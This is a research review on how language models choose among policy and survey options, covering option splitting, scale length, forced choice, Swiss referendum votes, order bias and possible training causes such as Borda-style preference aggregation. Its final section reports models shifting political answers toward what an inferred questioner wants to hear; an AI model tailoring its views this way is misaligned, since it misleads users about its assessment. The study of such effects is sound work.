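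### Copying and merging options

Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026), in *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, split one option into several paraphrases in a task where models classify customer requests. In one example, a customer asks about a credit card's interest rate and annual fee. Given four options, a small model called Laya gave 91% to the correct one, about card terms, and 3% to one about finding a cash machine. When Ahmmed and Tuhin added five paraphrases of the cash machine option, the correct option fell to 17% and the six cash machine options together received 82%. Across 100 requests, adding five paraphrases of a wrong option cut the model's accuracy from 88% to 56%.

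Luce's ratio rule accounts for only a small part of the fall in that example. If each paraphrase had received the same weight as the original option, the correct answer's probability would have fallen to 0.91 / (1 + 5 × 0.03), or about 79%. The model's scores must also have changed when the list got longer. Ahmmed and Tuhin attribute this to the options influencing one another inside the network. But a model that scores each option separately still got only 57% right with five paraphrases.

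A model can therefore pass a test of independence of irrelevant alternatives perfectly and still show partition dependence, favouring whichever side has more options. Under the ratio rule, a near-copy of an option gets a full share, drawn partly from every other option, as the red bus would draw from the car.

Some models handle copies better. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer to a choice between two, Jev's average probability for the right answer fell from 66% to 64%, whereas the ratio rule predicted about 49%. Almost all of the paraphrase's probability came from the original wording of the wrong answer. Kev-4B, which scores options separately, came close to the ratio rule's prediction. Longer lists did affect Jev. When the researchers added unrelated options, the odds between the two main answers typically changed by a factor of 1.3 with four options in total,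 2 with 32 and 2.8 with 255. Most policy questions offer few enough options to fall at the low end of that range.

Merging two options can lower their combined share by more than it would if the model gave every option an equal share. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, the smallest model gave 98% to "upper left". When the researchers joined that option to "bottom right" with the word "or", the merged option got 31%, and the model chose "center". Across 3,427 merged options, this model gave "A or B" an average of 11.5 points less than A and B had received as separate options.

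Equal shares could explain part of this loss, since merging two of four options reduces their combined fraction of the menu from 1/2 to 1/3. But 31% of the merged options scored at least five points below their likelier member. Equal shares can't explain that, because a merged option has a larger fraction of the menu than either member had alone (1/3 against 1/4). The model's views can't explain it either, because any view that favours A also favours "A or B". Noh and colleagues found that averaging the two members' strengths predicted the result better than adding them, so the model may treat "A or B" as something between A and B.

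The average loss was smaller in the largest model, at 5.4 points. Training the smallest model on correct answers didn't remove the loss, but training it on regrouped versions of the same questions cut the average mismatch between the original and regrouped answers from 14.8 to 5.8 points. Every merged option listed its members, so the results may not apply to a range such as "$10 to $15", the usual way policy menus combine wages.

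Asking a question in stages is another way to regroup the options. A tester could first ask whether the minimum wage should rise and then ask by how much. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared the probabilities that Jev and Laya gave to broad categories with the totals for the narrower labels inside them. When the models chose among the narrow labels directly, 22% to 35% of Jev's probability and 42% to 69% of Laya's moved to a different broad category. These figures show that the format matters, but they don't show whether categories with more labels gained probability.

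The number of separate items can also affect how models weigh evidence. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that splitting the same evidence into more records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and that wrongly merging records reduced it by 9 to 32. Three short arguments for a $17 wage might therefore influence a model more than the same case made in a single paragraph.

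### Adding points to a scale

Researchers can also change the number of options while keeping an equal number on each side. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, rate the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from American news. The models also rated the tone of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points. Some included negative numbers, and some allowed decimals. The researchers then sorted each rating into the lower, middle or upper third of its scale.

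Changing one feature of the scale moved 18% to 20% of the texts into a different third, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning. Giving the models a detailed scoring guide made almost no difference, and more reasoning helped only slightly.

Rounding probably explains some of these changes. A rating 65% of the way from left to right is in the middle third of a 21-point scale, but the nearest point on a five-point scale is 75% of the way across, in the upper third. The middle third also contains a different fraction of the points on each scale, so a model picking points at random would land there 33% of the time on a 21-point scale but only 20% of the time on a five-point scale. Random choice can't explain every preference for the centre, though, because the models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested chose the exact middle more often than chance on scales of three, five and eleven points.

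Jo and colleagues also found that models placed 44% to 67% of the political sentences in the middle third, depending on the scale, although only 19% came from outlets that media raters classed as centrist. The high share in the middle could reflect central tendency, but it may also be correct, because the prompt told the models to use the midpoint when a sentence showed no clear leaning, and left-wing and right-wing outlets also print many neutral sentences.

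### Splitting policy options

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that splits or merges the options in a policy question put to a language model. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which compares ways of using language models to simulate political surveys, leaves further changes to the answer scale, such as removing the midpoint, to future research.

The effect on policy menus is hard to predict from paraphrases because policy options differ in meaning. Six descriptions of a cash machine search all mean the same thing, but a model may respond differently to "under $12" and "$12 to $14.99" because they are different policies. As with adding a third option, any effect should be easiest to see on questions where the model's answers already vary between runs.

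However, uneven menus are already in use. In Mahajan and colleagues' test of conflicting values, two of the four answers were neutral. If a model's underlying rate of neutrality were 40% and w were 0.6, it would choose a neutral answer from that menu 44% of the time. Combining the two neutral answers into one would reduce that rate to 37%, even if the model's views stayed the same.

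## What do models do when no middle option is offered?

Yes-or-no votes and answer scales with an even number of options have no middle option. A model that would otherwise answer near the centre has to take a side, refuse, or default to a pattern such as choosing option A. Researchers have mostly used these formats to measure whether models lean left or right, and part of the lean they find may come from forcing the model to choose.

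*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, which offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. Most earlier studies had forced models to pick one of the four. The paper found that models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also varied with how the prompt forced a choice, and changed again when the models could write freely. A political score from one format may therefore be a poor guide to how a model answers in another.

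### A questionnaire and a ballot

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared two formats without a middle, both from Swiss politics. The first was Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. Its 2023 questionnaire includes a question about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The possible answers are "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no", which count as 100, 75, 25 and 0. The analysis covers 67 questions and 66 models, which also saw arguments for and against each proposal. Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house, using the formula

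agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − party's answer)² / 100²)

Squaring the difference means that small disagreements cost little:

| Model's answer | Party's answer | Agreement on the four-point scale | Agreement if both could only say yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Rather yes | 94 | 100 |
| Rather yes | Rather no | 75 | 0 |
| Rather yes | No | 44 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |

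The second format was a ballot. Barmettler gave nine leading models the official voting booklet's summary for each of 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer yes or no. A model's agreement with a party was the percentage of referendums on which its answer matched the party's official recommendation.

One of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 98% of the ballots when it saw only the German summary, so the main comparison covers the other eight. It refused only 13% when it saw the whole booklet. Gemini also refused too many Smartvote questions to be included in that analysis. The results therefore leave out the models that most often avoid taking sides. When an included model didn't answer a Smartvote question, the analysis filled in a neutral 50, which the questionnaire didn't offer as an answer. Filling in other values led to the same conclusion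 about where the models stood as a group.

To compare the formats, Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and calculated, for each model, the Spearman correlation between a party's rank and the model's agreement with that party. A negative correlation means that the model tends to agree less with parties further to the right.

| | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Answers available | 4 | 2 |
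| Average correlation for the eight models | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Models with a significant correlation | 6 | 0 |
| Social Democrats compared with the Centre party | Social Democrats ahead by 4 points | Centre party ahead by 22 points |

The correlation rose for all eight models. A test comparing the two sets of correlations gave p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with eight models. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points between the formats, while agreement with the centre-right Liberals fell by only 6. Five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre party on the referendums. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it favoured on the ballot.

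### Is this centrism?

Barmettler concludes that the models are progressive on abstract questions and centrist on real decisions. "Centrist" here means that a model's yes and no votes, taken together, resemble the recommendations of parties in the centre. No single vote can show this, because each ballot has only two answers and neither is the middle. A model could vote this way without choosing the middle option when one is offered, and vice versa.

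The correlation is weak evidence of a peak in the centre, and the party-by-party figures are better evidence. The correlation measures whether agreement rises or falls from left to right, so a symmetrical peak would give a correlation of about zero. With only six parties, it also has to reach about 0.89 to be significant.

The contrast with Smartvote is also less sharp than the paper's title suggests. When Barmettler used the same Smartvote answers to place the models on a map of Swiss politicians, their average position was closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party. A question about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs also seems too specific to call abstract, especially when the prompt includes arguments for and against it. The referendum prompts in the main comparison had no such arguments. The two formats also asked about different proposals, which could explain part of the shift.

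Changing the scale could have contributed too. Barmettler argues that reducing four answers to two lowers agreement but can't reverse its direction. That isn't true in general. Suppose a model answers three questions "rather yes", "rather yes" and "no":

- A left-wing party answers "rather no", "rather no" and "no". It gets 83% agreement on the four-point scale, but only 33% if everyone must say yes or no.
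- A right-wing party answers "rather yes", "rather yes" and "yes". It gets 67% on both.

The model seems closer to the left on one scale and closer to the right on the other, even though its positions are the same. This doesn't show that the same thing happened with Smartvote. Converting the recorded Smartvote answers to yes and no and recalculating the correlations would show whether it did. According to its limitations section, the paper can't fully separate the effect of the scale from a real change in behaviour.

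Memory is a more serious problem. The models' training data probably included news about many of these referendums, and GPT-5.4 matched the actual result on 47 of the 48. A model that copied every result would agree with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side. Parties in the centre can be expected to win more often than parties at the ends, so such a model would look centrist without having any political views. Perfect memory of the results could therefore explain the shift to the centre, contrary to Barmettler's argument that knowing who won doesn't determine which party a model agrees with.

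Testing a model on votes held after its release is a good way to check whether it has memorized the results. Command A matched 80% of earlier results and 75% of later ones, and Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop is significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so a single vote changes the later match rate by 12.5 percentage points. Memorization is a poor explanation for the matches by Llama and Mistral, because their answers often changed with the language of the question. It remains plausible for GPT-5.4, which gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 98% of votes.

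### Voting No on everything

Two of the eight models reached their ballot results by a much simpler route. Grok 4.20 voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8. On 23 of the ballots a yes vote was the progressive choice, and on 17 it was the conservative one:

| Model | No votes overall | No on progressive proposals | No on conservative proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 94% | 91% | 94% |
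| Mistral Large | 83% | 78% | 88% |

Neither model treated the two kinds of proposal significantly differently. Barmettler calls this aversion to change, which describes the votes better than centrism does. In the minimum-wage example, always voting No would mean rejecting a raise to $12, a raise to $17 and a cut to $5.15, so the wage would stay at $7.25. A chooser who always takes the middle option would pick $12 when offered $7.25, $12 and $17.

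The No-voter can look left-wing, right-wing or centrist, depending on which proposals are on the ballot. Its agreement with a party is the share of votes on which that party recommended No. It will match the parties that oppose wage raises if the ballot contains only raises, and those that defend the current wage if it contains only cuts. A mixture can make it look moderate. Barmettler notes that left-wing parties disproportionately recommended change in these referendums, so a No-voter would agree less with the left even if it held no right-wing views.

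But this can't explain the whole shift, because correlations also rose for the other six models, which voted yes on 45% to 65% of the German ballots, roughly an even split.

It is also unclear whether the No votes reflect a preference for current law, since a real preference shouldn't depend on the language of the booklet. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German, 19% in French, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh, though it refused so many Romansh questions that the Romansh figure rests on about 28 answers. Grok's yes share varied less across the four languages, from 6% to 17%, but it rose from 6% to 25% when Grok was given the full booklet in German.

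A tendency to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions could produce the same votes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models choices about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void, then reworded them as yes-or-no questions. In English, all five models rejected the first label more often in the yes-or-no form. GPT-4o chose the second label 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the original form and answered "no" 2,145 times in the yes-or-no form. The German results were mixed. Rejections more than tripled for a small Mistral model but fell by 24% for GPT-4o.

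Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" whatever it means, because they still said it often when the question was "Do you disagree?" The English counts look more like a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes, unless the models misread the double negative. In the "Do you disagree?" version, "no" means accepting the first label. GPT-4o would have had to say it 2,129 times to match its original answers, but said it only 1,476 times. It was rejecting the first label in both versions.

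These texts have nothing to do with policy, so a model can produce extra No votes for reasons unrelated to politics. Rewriting a ballot so that "yes" keeps the current law would help separate the explanations. A model averse to change should switch to voting yes, while a model that rejects whatever it is asked should keep voting no.

### Votes in other parliaments

Barmettler predicts that models will move to the right whenever they face concrete tradeoffs, in any country. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They asked models to vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary proposals, with an option to abstain in the Spanish test. They then placed each model on an economic scale and a social one, using the parties' real votes and experts'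 ratings of those parties.

The models took positions in the centre or on the centre-left, well away from conservative parties. In Norway they were close to the progressive parties. In the Netherlands their economic positions resembled those of centre-left parties. On social questions there, they scored around 5 or 6, near moderate parties, while the progressive parties scored 1 or 2. In Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre.

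Models forced to vote on real proposals therefore don't always agree with the centre-right. But the comparison is an imperfect test of the prediction, because Chen and colleagues gave the models only the part of each proposal that calls for action, without costs or counterarguments. Most of the models were also small and old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and a weak model may end up near the middle of the map because it votes more or less at random.

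### Telling a model to be a centrist

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, examined the individual answers behind the average score. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, using 300 combinations of language, wording and answer order. In one condition, they told the models to answer as a centrist. For each model, they measured how often its most likely answer was one of the two "strong" ones, and how often that answer moved its economic score to the left. Random answers would give 50% on both measures.

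| Model | Strong answers: no instruction | Strong answers: centrist | Left-wing answers: no instruction | Left-wing answers: centrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 79% | 76% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 19% | 61% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 21% | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 53% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 41% | 67% | 64% |

Telling the larger models to be centrist made their answers milder, but they mostly stayed on the same side. The results were similar for the social statements. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of strong answers fell from 57% to 26%, while the share in the libertarian direction barely changed, from 70% to 71%. On a menu of $7.25, $12, $17 and $22, this would be like moving from $22 to $17 but rarely to $12.

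A total score moves closer to the centre when every answer is toned down, or when strong left-wing answers are mixed with strong right-wing ones, as some moderate voters do. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, gave strong answers most of the time, but they leaned left and right equally often and cancelled out. Debevc and colleagues interpret its central score as a sign that it was barely responding to the statements.

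The centrist instruction changed how strongly the models answered much more than it changed which side they took. A left-wing share of 64% doesn't prove that the instruction failed. The test dates from 2001, and its zero point isn't the position of the average voter today, so a real moderate might also take the left-wing side of more than half the statements.

### Always picking "A"

When a model has no clear preference between two options, it may choose based on the order in which they are listed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran thousands of forced choices between two outcomes, showing each pair in both orders. When the choice was between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o picked "A" both times, so it took whichever came first. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000.

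An option's letter affected the models' choices only when the two outcomes were close in value. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that some models express indifference by always picking "A" when the format gives them no other way to do so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same with "B". The researchers also found that treating such pairs as a 50–50 split made the models' other choices easier to predict, across a wide range of models. This supports the view that an answer that changes with the order of the options is weak evidence of what the model prefers.

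It is less clear that the models are expressing anything. A small bias toward any option labelled "A" would decide the choice when a model values the options almost equally and have no effect when it strongly prefers one, which is the pattern with the car. The distinction hardly matters for measuring preferences, because both accounts imply that the model had no strong preference between the car and $3,000.

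It matters that testers check both orders, because a model that favours an answer for its position can appear to have an ideology on a long questionnaire. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always chose the first answer on the Political Compass Test, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10.

Yes-or-no votes are harder to correct in this way, because swapping "yes" and "no" in the instructions doesn't change what the words mean. A model with no preference about a referendum might settle on No, as GPT-4o settled on "A". This could explain some of Grok's and Mistral's votes, but nobody has tested it.

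### Does forced choice create the left-wing lean?

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) argues that the left-wing lean found in many studies may come from the questionnaire format. When a questionnaire allows only agreement or disagreement, a model cannot answer that there are good arguments on both sides. It has to choose one, and its default answers may happen to be the ones the questionnaire counts as left-wing. On this view, a model that was free to qualify its answers would show no lean.

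Tam had two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with post-training and one without, continue 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about contested issues. The version without post-training often took a side. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege", and predicted that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The version with post-training called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments for and against. Tam reports that this version produced neutral, balanced text in every case.

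This shows that one small model can be balanced when it writes freely. Tam didn't give the model a questionnaire, so the result doesn't show that forced choice would have made it lean left. The comparison is with other researchers' results on other models.

The Swedish writing study by Bruinsma and colleagues tests more broadly how models respond without a list of answers to choose from. OpenAI's model was mostly neutral, as Tam's argument predicts, but the other five took sides more often, so letting models write freely doesn't generally make them balanced.

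Taking a side didn't necessarily reflect a political lean, though. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79). Those proposals are politically opposed, so the models seem to have argued for whichever one the prompt gave them. Grok was more consistent, opposing a third legal gender and strongly supporting the repeal (+1.92). It also supported making health and school staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the others averaged about zero. Grok's answers show that a political lean, in this case a conservative one, can appear in free writing too.

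Bruinsma and colleagues also measured each model's average distance from the eight parties in parliament. All six models were nominally closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The absence of a clear party lean when models could write freely fits Tam's argument, but the support is weaker than it looks because the measure works badly for neutral texts. A model that is neutral on everything scores 0 on every proposal, so the party closest to it would be the one with the mildest positions, whatever side they were on.

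Other results suggest that the format does not create the lean by itself. Smartvote and the Swiss referendums both forced the models to choose, but only one produced strong agreement with the left, so the subject and wording of the questions must also matter. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models about the same issues in both multiple-choice and free-text formats, and the positions from the two had a correlation of 0.58 for the seven open-weight models. If the format alone created the lean, the two sets of positions should have been nearly unrelated.

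Debevc and colleagues let some of their models write a free answer before choosing one of the four options. The scores moved further in the left-wing and libertarian directions, by 0.65 and 0.72 points in ordinary chat and by 1.91 and 1.54 points when the models reasoned at length first. Under Tam's account, the lean should have weakened. However, only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the two formats, and the ordinary-chat differences could be chance. The models also still had to pick an option at the end, so they never had the freedom Tam describes.

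Forced choice probably exaggerates a lean more often than it creates one. A model with no lean should scatter its answers when the tester varies the order of the options, as Gemma 3 1B did. The larger models in that study chose the left-wing side of about two-thirds of the economic statements, which requires some consistent tendency, however weak. Without a neutral answer, even a slight preference is recorded as choosing a side, so a small lean that would be hard to notice in a heavily qualified essay can look like a firm political position after 62 forced choices.

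## Why might training produce a preference for the middle?

Nobody has yet shown that language models favour the middle option on policy menus, so the causes below are possible explanations for a tendency that may be rare. Some would give a model a moderate favourite, such as $12, which it would choose from both of the overlapping wage menus. Only a cause that makes the model's choice depend on the other options offered would produce the switch from $12 to $17.

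Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, often called instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

### Instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias*, from 2023, is early evidence that post-training affects how models respond to decoys. It asked models to choose between phones, cars, frying pans and houses, each described by a price and a quality rating. The score is the target's share of choices with a decoy on the menu minus its share without one, so 0.20 means a rise of 20 percentage points:

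| Models compared | Dearer target: before | Dearer target: after | Cheaper target: before | Cheaper target: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B and its chat version | 0.03 | 0.24 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The score rose in five of the six comparisons, though one rise was tiny. But a human-like decoy effect requires a positive score, and only three of the six scores were positive after post-training. Two other biases increased more consistently: a preference for guaranteed outcomes over better gambles, and a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

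Some of the rise is probably unrelated to decoys. The original GPT-3 almost always chose the last option. The prompts include every order of the options, so a model that always chose the last one would pick the target in 1/2 of the two-option prompts and 1/3 of the three-option prompts, for a score of −0.17. GPT-3 scored −0.15 and −0.17. Its scores may have moved towards zero simply because post-training made its choices depend on the products.

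In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), three of the same researchers, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, later looked for the origin of such biases. They trained two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, repeating each combination three times. They then scored the resulting models on 32 biases and checked whether models resembled each other more when they shared pretraining or instruction data. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no real grouping, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03. Pretraining mattered more, although even that grouping was loose.

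This doesn't overturn the 2023 result. If both instruction datasets had strengthened a bias equally, comparing them would not have revealed it. Pretraining may set the pattern of a model's biases while post-training brings it out. The 32 biases did not include the decoy or compromise effect, and the most similar one tested, a preference for the status quo, was very unstable. One model scored −0.01, 0.05 and 0.52 on it in three training runs that differed only in random seed. A bias in a single finished model is therefore weak evidence about what a training method does in general.

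### Imitating neutral answers

A model can also learn to be neutral by copying neutral examples, and the evidence for this is much more direct. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on contested subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as support, neutral or oppose.

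WildChat and Alpaca are two popular instruction datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. Training the smaller Llama on WildChat raised its neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. Developers typically use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, with no political aim, so a model can pick up another chatbot's neutrality by accident.

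Instruction-tuned models seem to be neutral more often than their base versions. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, tuning raised the share of neutral reactions to politicians' posts from 3% to 22% for Gemma, from 0% to 11% for Llama and from 5% to 16% for Qwen. Even after tuning, more than three quarters of each model's reactions were not neutral.

Imitation can also move a model away from the centre. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), the base model already gave the liberal group's position on 82% of political survey questions. After training on one group's answers, the model scored 93% on a measure of how far it had settled on a single default. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that three base models were near the political centre and their instruction-tuned versions had moved left, close to strong Democrats. *Only a Little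 to the Left* (2025) also found base models clustered around the centre.

These results could still be consistent with a trend towards the middle, despite appearing to show the opposite. A base model's central average may come from evenly spread answers or from strong ones that cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues found this cancelling in the 43 models they tested, which had moderate overall scores but strongly partisan positions on particular topics. Post-training may well make models neutral more often while pushing their remaining answers to one side, and an average score doesn't show those two changes separately.

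### A narrower range of political signals

Tam looked for the effect of post-training inside Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, this model represents a text as 4,096 numbers. Tam fed the tuned version 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and fitted a formula, called a probe, that predicts the author's party from the numbers at layer 18 of 32. The probe gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum is the text's partisan score:

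score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

where h stands for the model's numbers and w for the weights. Republican tweets tend to score above zero and Democratic tweets below it. Given one tweet from each party, the probe gives the Republican one the higher score about 94% of the time.

Tam then scored the 84 unfinished sentences from the writing experiment, using the same probe for both versions of the model:

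| Scores for the 84 sentences | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.50 | −0.01 |
| Highest | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| Range | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The range shrank more than fourfold, and the text became balanced. Tam concludes that post-training compresses the partisan signal and stops it from shaping the output, but leaves the underlying partisan structure in the model.

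The size of the compression is uncertain because Tam trained the probe on the tuned version. Tam warns that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as left-wing or right-wing. Those scores also look out of scale. The highest, for an unfinished sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation, is about twelve standard deviations above the average for Republican tweets (mean 0.08, standard deviation 0.10). It seems more likely that the probe fits the base model badly than that this sentence is so much more partisan than a typical Republican tweet. Training a second probe on the base model would help show how much of the compression is real.

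The probe's scores also depend on writing style. After post-training, the scores clustered around 0.17, on the Republican side, though the text didn't lean right. Tam traces about two thirds of this offset to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet. Much of the rest comes from a formal, list-like style that was more common among the Republican tweets.

Compression is a plausible explanation for why this one small model completes sentences with mild political text, but applying it to multiple-choice questions is a guess. If training weakened a model's preference between $7.25 and $22, something else would have to determine its answer, which might be a tendency to pick the middle position, the letter A or the word "no". Compression would make a middle default easier to produce, but it would not explain why the model chose the middle.

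### Raters with unknown views

Simonson's account suggests another cause, which nobody appears to have tested in models. In that account, people look for an option that is easy to defend when they don't know the tastes of those who will judge them. Preference training puts a model in a similar position, because it rewards answers that please raters whose politics are usually not disclosed to the model. If some raters would mark down $7.25 and others $22, the safest answer is somewhere in between. After many such comparisons, a model might learn to choose the middle of any set of options, which would produce the switch from $12 to $17.

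The human evidence supports only part of this analogy. In Simonson's main experiment, expecting to be judged strengthened the decoy effect but barely changed the compromise effect. If models behaved like his students, unknown raters should increase their susceptibility to decoys more than their preference for middle options.

Some evidence suggests that balanced answers are a safe choice with a mixed audience. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people rated AI answers on 20 political issues. The balanced answer did best on a measure of equal approval from liberals and conservatives on 60% of issues, compared with 15% for the runner-up. But each group gave higher approval to answers that took its own side. A model with information about a rater's politics could therefore get higher ratings by agreeing, and balance would help mainly when it lacked that information.

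Preference training doesn't always make models more neutral. Bhatia and colleagues report results for three subjects and three training methods on one widely used preference dataset, and the neutral share fell in all nine cases, by 5 to 24 percentage points. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the dataset's ratings came from AI and its preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions, which gave models little incentive to move in either direction. When the researchers built a dataset whose paired answers took opposite sides, one method raised support on immigration by 53 points.

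Preference training could also favour compromises because of how it combines raters' votes, even if no rater cares whether an answer is easy to defend. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters differ in ways the training data doesn't record, the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to an alternative.

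Suppose 60% of raters rank $12 first, $17 second and $22 last, while 40% rank $17 first, $22 second and $12 last. The head-to-head results are:

- $12 gets 60% against $17 and 60% against $22, an average of 60%
- $17 gets 40% against $12 and 100% against $22, an average of 70%
- $22 gets 40% against $12 and 0% against $17, an average of 20%

Training would give $17 the highest score, although most raters prefer $12 to either alternative. If the data had compared only $12 and $17, $12 would have won by 60 to 40. Adding $22, which is nobody's first choice, makes the middle option win without any rater changing their mind. The Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness that current preference training inherits.

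The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, which real datasets don't provide. The result also concerns the options in the training data, not the menu a user later presents. A model that learned to favour $17 in this way would choose it from both overlapping menus. Vote counting can therefore explain why training might favour a compromise policy, but it can't by itself explain a habit of choosing the middle option on whatever menu is presented.

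An experiment could test the rater hypothesis by training three copies of a model on the same questions. The first copy's raters would all share one political view. The second would have raters from both sides, with each rater's side stated in the prompt, and the third would have the same mixed raters without labels. Each copy would then choose from overlapping menus on subjects left out of the training. If the hypothesis is right, the third copy would switch to whichever option is in the middle of each menu more than the other two copies would. If it favoured particular moderate options but didn't switch when the menu changed, vote counting would be enough to explain the result.

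### Extremes the model never produces

Preference training can reward an answer only if it is among those being compared. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, found that this can leave a model's writing milder than instructed. They tested emotion rather than policy, training Llama 3.1 8B to write in a requested tone on a scale from −1 (most unpleasant) to +1 (most pleasant). They then used a separate model to measure the tone of its output.

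The main measure is gain, the slope of the achieved tone against the requested tone. Gain is 1 if a model follows requests exactly and 0 if it ignores them. After preference training, the gain was 0.26, so moving the request from one end of the scale to the other, a distance of 2, moved the tone by only about 0.5. On a second scale, from calm to excited, the gain was 0.13. The model usually shifted its tone in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.94 between requested and achieved pleasantness, but by much less than requested.

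Kim and Khalid trace the problem to the drafts used in training. The model wrote several drafts for each prompt, and training favoured the ones closest to the requested tone. On average, the strongest draft, pleasant or unpleasant, reached only 0.22 on the pleasantness scale. If the target is 0.9 and no draft exceeds 0.22, training can favour the 0.22 draft but has no 0.9 draft to reward. Requesting extreme tones more often and sampling more drafts, with greater variety, raised the gain to 0.40.

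This supports their explanation, although they changed several things at once and didn't isolate the effect of each. The model that wrote the drafts had also already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show whether its mildness came from that tuning or from pretraining.

The same thing could happen when a model argues for a policy. If every draft of a speech for a $22 minimum wage is lukewarm, preference training can only favor the least lukewarm one. This explanation is weaker when the model chooses from a menu, because the $22 option is already written out and the model only has to give its letter. A model might still choose that letter too rarely for training to reinforce it. If it picks $22 once in 1,000 runs, a batch of 16 responses has about a 1.6% chance of including it. But this would hold back any option the model rarely chose, including the middle one, so missing samples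 can preserve a preference for the middle but don't explain how it started.

### Guessing who is asking

A model may also base its answer on who it infers is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this in April 2026 with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They collected 30,990 answers to political questions asked with and without a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

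On 500 questions that strongly divide Americans by party, they checked whether each model's answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. On 30 of the most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear:

| Stated asker | Questions where the model was closer to Democrats | Models said the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
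| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

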